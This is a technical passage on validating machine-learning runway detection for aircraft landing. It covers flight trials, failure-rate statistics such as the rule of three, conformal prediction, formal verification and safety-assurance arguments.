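A Cessna 182 carried a 12-megapixel camera under its right wing. The system used two networks, the second working on a crop of 128 by 128 pixels. It needed the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position, and it smoothed the result over time. A tablet displayed the guidance, and a pilot flew the aircraft. The system was meant for clear daylight with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, at distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles.

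The summary counts eighteen approaches, which matches the main account if one leaves out the landing that ended each flight:

| Runway | Training approaches | Flown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4, midday | Accurate guidance; runway briefly lost during hard turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4, midday | Worked twice; no guidance twice |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3, low sun | Worked despite glare; distance and height slightly too small |
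| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, into dusk | First engaged at 1.4 nautical miles, later closer in, but always beyond 1 |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | Worked by day at a steep 8 degrees; did not engage after sunset |

The system lost the runway because the computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or on about one frame in eight. In that time, an aircraft turning at 3 degrees a second moves the runway by about 150 pixels in the image, if the camera has a 2,000-pixel focal length. Daedalean had converted the networks with Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, without reducing their precision, and had re-evaluated them on the development data. Comparing outputs on stored images would not have revealed the problem, because the networks were slow rather than inaccurate.

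At Vero Beach 12L, a parallel runway came into view first. The system reported high uncertainty and gave no guidance, which is the right response. The distance error on 12R came from the database, which had the runway's width slightly wrong, so no test of the networks alone would have found it. If a 32-metre runway is listed as 30 metres wide, every distance comes out 6% short, or about 190 metres at 3 kilometres, although the angles remain correct.

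In the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. Daedalean measured sideways angles from a point 2,000 metres beyond the runway threshold, so 0.3 degrees is about 29 metres at the start of the approach and 13 metres at 0.3 nautical miles. The typical error may be much smaller than these bounds. But the team assumed that GPS could be off by 10 metres, so the flights could not have verified the 10-metre lateral limit used as an example in earlier sections.

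The appendix is less favourable than the main text: in two approaches on the second flight, the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The out-of-distribution detector was unfinished and switched off that day. Balduzzi and colleagues say the later version easily recognises this situation. Their hazard analysis rates undetected wrong guidance as major when a pilot is flying and catastrophic when the system lands unaided. The appendix also divides the approaches between the flights differently from the main text, so readers cannot reliably match its plots to runways.

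The FAA pilots reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view.

Tests on stored images also suggest that the network performs worse on new runways. At one stage of training, the median error in locating the runway threshold was 1.6 pixels on held-back images from the training flights and 17.3 pixels on runways excluded from training. On the excluded runways, only 27% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the network's own estimate, when about 68% should have. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways. They had no separate test set, so they used validation data.

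They also conclude that the system performed well, that they understood its failures, and that performance on unseen runways needs further work. The flights support the last two conclusions better than the first. *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a Daedalean press release published by AVweb, repeats that the system performed well but does not mention the wrong guidance.

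### Other flights and the auto-taxi case

Airbus had already gone further in closing the loop with its ATTOL project, in which an A350-1000 taxied, took off and landed automatically using image recognition. ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020) reports more than 500 flights, about 450 of which gathered video. Six flights, each with five take-offs and landings, tested autonomy, so about thirty landings tested the finished system. A later demonstrator, DragonFly, performed automated emergency landings and taxi assistance, according to Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*. In June 2026 Airbus still described its vision landing application as research and "far from commercial certification".

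Daedalean's later public flights tested traffic detection. Warwick, in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System*, reports that the system detected traffic at up to 2.5 nautical miles in trials on two helicopters. A tester cannot work out from a maximum range what share of the traffic at that range the system detected.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) is a good recent example of testing against a reference position. It compares positions from a runway-corner network and PnP with differential GPS on approaches to San Francisco and Atlanta. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each corner. Errors on training images are usually smaller than errors in service, so the researchers adjusted these estimates on images not used for training. The adjusted estimates matched the errors on landing data well. The dataset is internal, which is a common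 obstacle in this field. Bougacha and colleagues note that most published landing systems rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

The auto-taxi case that EASA studied with Boeing illustrates the objectives, but it is not evidence that a taxi system has passed its integration tests. The simulator studies of TaxiNet better show what such tests have to catch, such as the effect of the aircraft's own shadow, which depends on where the camera sits, and small errors that matter only when the system steers by them. Feeding stored images to the flight computer checks its speed and outputs, but finding these other faults requires tests with the camera in its final position and the steering loop closed.

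A ground vehicle is a useful intermediate step. Airbus (2024) planned to validate its Optimate project's algorithms on an electric truck that reproduces an A350 cockpit and drives along runways, before a gate-to-gate mission on a test aircraft. A truck can repeat a taxi route many times in real light, but it does not cast an airliner's shadow, and its cameras may sit at a different height.

### What flights can supply

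Flights show what the installed camera records, including vibration, reflections and exposure problems that a filter designer may not think of. Engineers can also check a simulator against the flight images by using the reference track to render every frame at the same position and time of day.

Rare conditions are hard to capture in flight. Balduzzi and colleagues divided three position parameters into ten ranges each, and their images covered about 700 of the 1,000 combinations. Most of the missing combinations were too dangerous to practise in flight. The images also included too few examples of bad weather, deserts and runways wider than 50 metres. Waiting for a particular mix of haze and low sun at an unseen airport could take months, so simulators have to cover most of these cases.

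Hostile conditions are also hard to arrange in flight, but a tester can avoid open-air transmissions by feeding a false position to the landing software alone while the pilot navigates with the aircraft's normal instruments. This tests the cross-check with a real camera in flight, but not the receiver. Flights can also confirm the most damaging printed patterns found in simulation, though testing hundreds of designs this way would cost too much.

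### What to rerun after a change

Every change invalidates some of the evidence. This is a reasonable minimum:

| Change | Stress tests | Adversarial tests | Spoofing tests | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All, including the failure search | Replay old images, then attack afresh | Cross-checks that use the camera | Replay recordings, then a few new approaches |
| New converter, library or computer | Paired comparison in every condition; all if it exceeds the tolerance | Replay old images and attack the converted model | Cross-checks, if outputs or timing change | Replay at full speed on the new computer |
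| New camera or lens | All, with filters matched to the new camera | All, at the new image scale | Cross-checks that use the camera | New campaign |
| New airports | Images of those airports | Patterns on surfaces near the new runways | Parallel runways and available radio aids | Approaches at a sample of them |

Retraining the perception model doesn't change the satellite receiver, so developers don't have to test again whether the receiver accepts false signals. The alarm that compares camera and satellite positions needs a new test, because its false-alarm rate depends on the camera's errors. A developer who trains on images from flight recordings has to fly the next test campaign at other airports.

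A new camera invalidates more than any other change in the table. Doubling the focal length from 3,000 to 6,000 pixels makes distant runways easier to measure, but it also means a 3-metre upright pattern spans 47 pixels from about 380 metres away instead of 190 metres. Old recordings no longer represent the images the network will receive, and noise and blur need measuring again.

Adding airports doesn't change the model, so results for the old ones remain valid. The new airports may have a parallel runway, a river that resembles a runway, or a wrong runway width in the database, all of which caused problems in Florida. Checking the database entries against survey data takes little effort and should be done before the first flight.

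## What can be inferred from the results

If the final version of a landing system, running on its own flight computer, completes a test campaign without a failure, its true failure rate is probably still above zero. The upper limit that the tests place on this rate depends on the number of independent trials, which is often much smaller than it looks.

### The rule of three

If the system fails on a share p of landings, and the landings are independent, the chance of n landings in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out any p that would make such a clean run very unlikely, conventionally less than 5%. The largest p that remains possible solves this equation:

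(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 landings takes about 300,000 landings without a failure. If one landing fails, the number needed rises to about 474,000. At 80 seconds an approach, a simulator running in real time would take nine months to run the 300,000 landings.

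Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest aviation limits. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per landing would take three billion landings without a failure. Valentin and colleagues estimate that there are roughly forty million commercial flights a year worldwide, so all the world's airlines would need 75 years to complete that many landings.

Testing can feasibly demonstrate the failure rates required of less critical functions. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose treating the network as a black box and estimating its failure probability over the operational design domain (ODD), much as engineers qualify hardware. Their illustrative hazard table allows the network to miss a runway once in 10,000 approaches, because conventional software checks its output. Demonstrating that rate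 takes 30,000 approaches without a miss. The table allows a wrong latitude only once in ten million approaches, which takes 30 million approaches without an error to demonstrate.

### Counting runways instead of images

The test set that Dario and colleagues used contains 2,212 images of 79 unseen runways. Their detector got a fifth of the images wrong. Even if a detector got every image right, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.14% (3/2,212) if each image counts as an independent trial, and 3.8% (3/79) if each runway counts as one.

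The 28 or so images of each runway share its surface, markings and surroundings. A detector confused by pale concrete will fail on most images of a concrete runway, and extra images of dark asphalt will not expose the problem. A standard formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m the number per runway, and ρ the correlation between results on the same runway. With ρ = 0.1, the 2,212 images are equivalent to about 600 independent ones, and the limit is 0.5%. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 150, and the limit is 2%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so has to take it from an earlier, worse version of the detector or use the cautious count of 79. Even 79 is too many if some runways are opposite ends of the same strip.

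Unlike the other limit, the 3.8% limit applies to the share of runways on which a batch of 28 images would contain at least one failure. An operator needs to know this before flying to a new airport. Simulating 300,000 approaches to the same 79 runways would not lower the limit.

### Adding up the conditions

Stress-test results can be combined into an overall failure rate with the sum introduced with the fog filters, using shares of approaches instead of shares of images. Durand and colleagues likewise recommend including rare cases in the test set and weighting them by how likely they are in operation.

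In this invented campaign, the last two columns show what each condition adds to the overall failure rate, first at the measured rate and then at its 95% upper limit:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Tests | Failures | Measured rate | Adds, measured | Adds, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or slight haze | 95% | 30,000 | 3 | 0.01% | 0.010% | 0.025% |
| Thick haze | 4.5% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.012% |
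| Low sun on a wet runway | 0.5% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.025% | 0.108% |

Low sun on a wet runway occurs in one approach in 200, yet it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the measured failure rate and three-quarters of the upper limit. It would account for most of the upper limit even without its single failure. With no failures in 20 trials, the failure rate in this condition could still be as high as 14%, which would add 0.07 percentage points to the overall upper limit, almost twice as much as the other two conditions together.

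Testers who want a lower overall limit should therefore fly or simulate more approaches to wet runways with a low sun, because another 30,000 clear approaches would barely lower it. If 300 trials with a wet runway and low sun confirmed the 5% rate, the upper limit for that condition would fall from about 22% to under 8%.

The share of approaches is uncertain as well. If wet runways and low sun coincide in 1% of approaches instead of 0.5%, their contribution doubles, and airport weather reports may not record the combination. The tester is also adding up three 95% limits. Each can be wrong one time in 20, so the tester can be only 85% confident that all three hold, unless each is calculated more strictly.

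### Why an attacker has no row in the table

Natural conditions such as sunset occur whether or not the detector can handle them, whereas an attacker looks for the conditions in which it fails. If a printed pattern fools the detector at one airport in 100, its average success rate across those airports is 1%, but an attacker who knows which one it is will choose that airport.

The number of attempts is also hard to predict, because it depends on motive, cost and whether the last attempt succeeded. Even interference that is probably not aimed at airliners can change abruptly, as the spoofing counts from the Gulf showed. A developer can use such counts, with a wide margin, to estimate how often aircraft will fly through interference meant for others, but not how often somebody will attack a particular landing system.

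A safety case can make a conditional claim, for example that someone who knows the network and can put up a 3-metre-wide pattern beside the runway cannot move the estimated position more than 10 metres sideways without triggering a warning. Testers can try to disprove that claim, while security specialists judge who could get such a pattern to the runway.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around each new output. For example, a tester can take 99 images that the network has not trained on, measure how far the runway's true left edge lies outside the predicted box in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th error on the list. If the tester moves the left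 side of every future box outwards by that amount, the box will contain the true left edge at least 90% of the time.

In general, with n calibration images and a tolerated miss rate α, the margin is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is:

P(truth lies inside the widened prediction) ≥ 1 − α

It holds for any network and any pattern of errors, provided the calibration and new images are "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics.

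Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, tried this with two small YOLO detectors on the LARD runway images. Like Cappi and colleagues, they wanted each box to contain the whole runway. They set α at 30% and divided it equally among the four sides of the box, 7.5% each, so that the 70% guarantee holds however the errors on the four sides are related. They used two types of margin, one a fixed number of pixels and the other proportional to the size of the box.

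| Detector | Boxes that contain the runway | Average margin per side | Usual score (mAP) | Score if the box must also contain the whole runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no margin | not reported | 0 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 77.1% | 8.8 px | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional margin | 75.9% | 12.2 px | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | not reported | 0 | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 75.7% | 7.0 px | 95.1 | 55.8 |
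| YOLOv6, proportional margin | 73.9% | 9.9 px | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Without an added margin, the predicted boxes almost never enclosed the whole runway, even for detectors with nearly perfect standard scores. Margins of about 10 pixels corrected most of these failures. All four versions exceeded the 70% target, probably because splitting the allowed error rate α among the sides of the box is conservative.

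A landing system would need far more than 70%. With four sides, the method requires at least 4/α − 1 calibration images, where α is the allowed miss rate. That is 399 images for a miss rate of 1% and about 400,000 for one in 100,000. The rule of three requires similar numbers.

The guarantee is also an average over all images, so 90% coverage could mean 95% on the nine-tenths taken in clear air and 45% on the hazy tenth. It does not apply to runways the detector misses, because there is no box to widen.

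Zouzou and colleagues seem to have split LARD's synthetic training images at random without grouping them by runway, since their 11,546 training images and 2,886 validation images are almost exactly 80% and 20% of the 14,433 available. The two sets may therefore show the same runways. If the calibration and evaluation images do too, the guarantee covers new pictures of those runways but not a new airport.

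When conditions shift, the guarantee fails without warning. Suppose errors on one side follow a bell curve and the margin covers 99% of them. If camera noise doubles the spread of the errors, the same margin covers only 88%, and misses rise from 1% to 12%. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires calibration data that match the test conditions. A developer can calibrate separately for haze, dusk and noise, given enough images of each, or rely on a runtime monitor to reject unfamiliar images. But the monitor that accepted most of the frosted-blur images would have left them with margins meant for sharp images.

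### Generalisation bounds

In Objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and in LM-14 for a check of those bounds against the test data. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. A bound states that the gap is smaller than some ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One classical version is:

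gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training images. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a family of models as the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way. It is huge for large networks. With d at one million and a million training images, the error rate in service could, under the formula, be 83 percentage points higher than in training, so the bound is useless. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, though it does not rule out tighter ones in future.

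As an alternative, EASA mentions bounds calculated from a separate test set, which do not depend on the size of the network. A standard bound is ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). For n = 2,212 independent images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is 2.9 percentage points, so a measured error of 20.2% would mean a true error between about 17% and 23%. For n = 79 independent runways, ε is 15 points and the range is 5% to 35%.

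Both kinds of bound assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the test images, so a bound calculated from synthetic images of clear-weather approaches does not apply to approaches in fog.

### What a formal proof covers

Test results are statements about samples, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a defined region.

Many verification programs calculate the range of possible values at each layer of the network. If one input to a calculation lies between 3 and 5 and another between 1 and 2, their difference must lie between 1 and 4. If the lowest possible score for "runway" stays above the threshold, no image in the region can make the detector miss the runway. The ranges tend to grow too wide from layer to layer. For example, a value between 0 and 1 minus itself is always 0, but a program that treats the two as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. Such a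 program may therefore be unable to decide whether a region is safe, even when it is.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete verifiers, which can handle large networks but do not always reach an answer, from complete verifiers, which always reach one but are limited to small networks. The leading programs combine the two methods by splitting a region into smaller pieces until each is decided or time runs out.

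Proving properties of object detectors remains difficult. An early verifier, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of making detectors harder to attack, describes a method that proves a lower limit on box overlap for detectors of a single object, but says such proofs do not yet work for large detection models and datasets. An object-detection problem in the 2026 verification competition uses a cut-down YOLO network and images of 52 by 52 pixels (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A detector that works on 640-by-640 images has about 150 times as many input pixels.

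The most relevant recent result for landing comes from Durand, Gariel and colleagues. Most robustness proofs allow each pixel to change separately, which is a poor model of a moving camera. Because a runway is flat, a single geometric formula describes how its image changes when the camera moves. They used this formula to calculate the range of values each pixel could take, and passed those ranges to a complete verifier. They tested the method on a small classifier, trained on LARD, that only decides whether a runway is visible.

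The answer could be proved to stay correct under camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres for 16% of the test images, and under rotations of up to 1 degree for 1%. These are small movements. An aircraft on approach covers 10 centimetres in about 1/700 of a second, and a sideways shift of that size moves a runway 3 kilometres away by a tenth of a pixel in a 3,000-pixel camera's image.

This supports EASA's view that formal methods are limited to local evaluations. At 3,000 metres from the aiming point, the landing cone is 420 metres wide and 84 metres high. If each proof covered a square 10 centimetres across, covering that cross-section would take about 3.5 million proofs for one runway in one lighting condition.

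A proof also depends on the program that produced it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in both the design and the code of earlier certification programs. Many verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact, but a flight computer rounds, so a proof about the trained model does not automatically hold for the model's 8-bit version.

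### Failed attacks and found failures

When an attack finds an image that makes the detector fail, anyone can rerun the image and confirm that this version of the model fails on it. This doesn't show that the failure matters in flight, because the image might lie outside the ODD or be physically impossible.

A failed attack may mean that no harmful change exists within the limit, or that the program did not find one. Programs can easily miss such changes, as did the gradient search that underestimated a runway detector's weakness to roll and contrast. A proof that no harmful change exists rules out this possibility for the region it covers, provided the verification program is sound.

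Attacks and proofs together give a minimum and a maximum for the share of images that are vulnerable. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 600 of 1,000 images and a verifier proves another 150 safe within the same limit. Between 60% and 85% of the images are then vulnerable, and a stronger attack or a more precise verifier would narrow the range. For the runway classifier, Durand, Gariel and colleagues give only the maximum, which is the 84% of images without a proof for the small shifts. Some of those images may lack a proof only because the verifier ran out of time, as it did 178 times in their tests on traffic signs.

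The competition treats evidence in the same way. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A correct proof or a correct violation earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Ladner and colleagues warn that small differences in software arithmetic can change the result from pass to fail for an input very close to the boundary. Aircraft testers should therefore replay known failures on the flight computer and keep any that disappear there as borderline cases.

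### Evidence from inside the network

Valentin and colleagues suggest examining which features a network relies on, since a good test score could come from a coincidence in the data. They counted how often each of the 512 internal patterns behind their runtime monitor appears in images from four of LARD 2.0's sources. They reasoned that a pattern appearing equally often in all four probably represents something real, such as a threshold marking, so they labelled the more evenly spread half "content" and the other half "style".

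The network's last layer placed about 82% of its weight on content patterns. A certification reviewer could check these patterns by looking at the image patches that activate them most strongly.

The comparison with a weaker network is less encouraging. A version trained without first learning from ordinary photographs had a median corner error of 3.2 pixels on test images, against 1.9 for the main version. Yet it placed 80% of its weight on content patterns, statistically the same share as the main version, so a reviewer could not use this figure to tell which network was better.

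The figure can still reveal when a network relies mostly on the look of one simulator. Valentin and colleagues present it as a necessary condition for approval and say that nobody can yet fully explain how such a network works. They also note that if all four sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method would label it as content. Removing individual patterns to see whether the output changes would give stronger evidence of what the network uses, but they have not yet done this. For now, this kind of analysis suits a developer looking for flaws in what a network has learned better than an applicant trying to support a failure rate.

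### Fitting the evidence into an assurance argument

An assurance argument connects evidence to a safety claim through stated premises, so that a reviewer can challenge each one. The FAA and NASA are considering a framework for such arguments, called the Overarching Properties, for software that existing standards do not suit. Under this framework, a product must have three properties. "Intent" means that its written requirements match what its users and other stakeholders want. "Correctness" means that it meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that any part the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

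*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues assume the highest assurance level, A, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning. Innocuity is the hardest property to show because nobody can identify which part of a neural network the requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues therefore ask developers to list every way the network could contribute to harm, including a wrong answer on an ordinary image, and to guard against each one in the network's own software or in the equipment that receives its output.

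The system has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check fails if the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same images. Suppose each network is wrong on one landing in 1,000. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion landings. If 1% of the errors had a shared cause, such as glare on a wet runway, all three would be wrong together about once in 100,000 landings, and the check would not detect the failure if they were wrong by the same amount.

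One requirement in the example is that training data cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations". This excludes deliberate attacks, so a developer who copied the requirement would have no reason to test printed patterns.

Paul and colleagues do not prescribe particular evidence. For a vision-based landing system, a developer might assign it like this:

| Property | Possible evidence |
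|---|---|
| Intent | The ODD, pass criteria in metres, and a check that the data match the expected conditions |
| Correctness | Results on unseen airports, weighted stress tests, conformal margins, and the same tests on the flight computer |
| Innocuity | Failure searches, adversarial and spoofing tests, and the monitor's record of catching wrong outputs |

Splitting a claim into parts can make it practical to test. The earlier landing example allowed 2 × 10⁻⁷ undetected wrong positions per landing. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 15 million landings without such an error. Testing the example's separate limits for the vision system, the monitor and the crew would take only 15,000 approaches without a wrong position, 300 wrong positions that the monitor always catches, and 30 simulator sessions in which the crew always notices the error.

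The example allows a less reliable vision system because it assumes that the vision system, monitor and crew fail independently. Testers can check this by putting all three in one simulator and reproducing the haze and low sun that are most likely to make them fail together. If the crew misses half of the errors that get past the monitor in haze, rather than the one in ten assumed in the example, the vision system can make only one-fifth as many errors in haze as the example allows.
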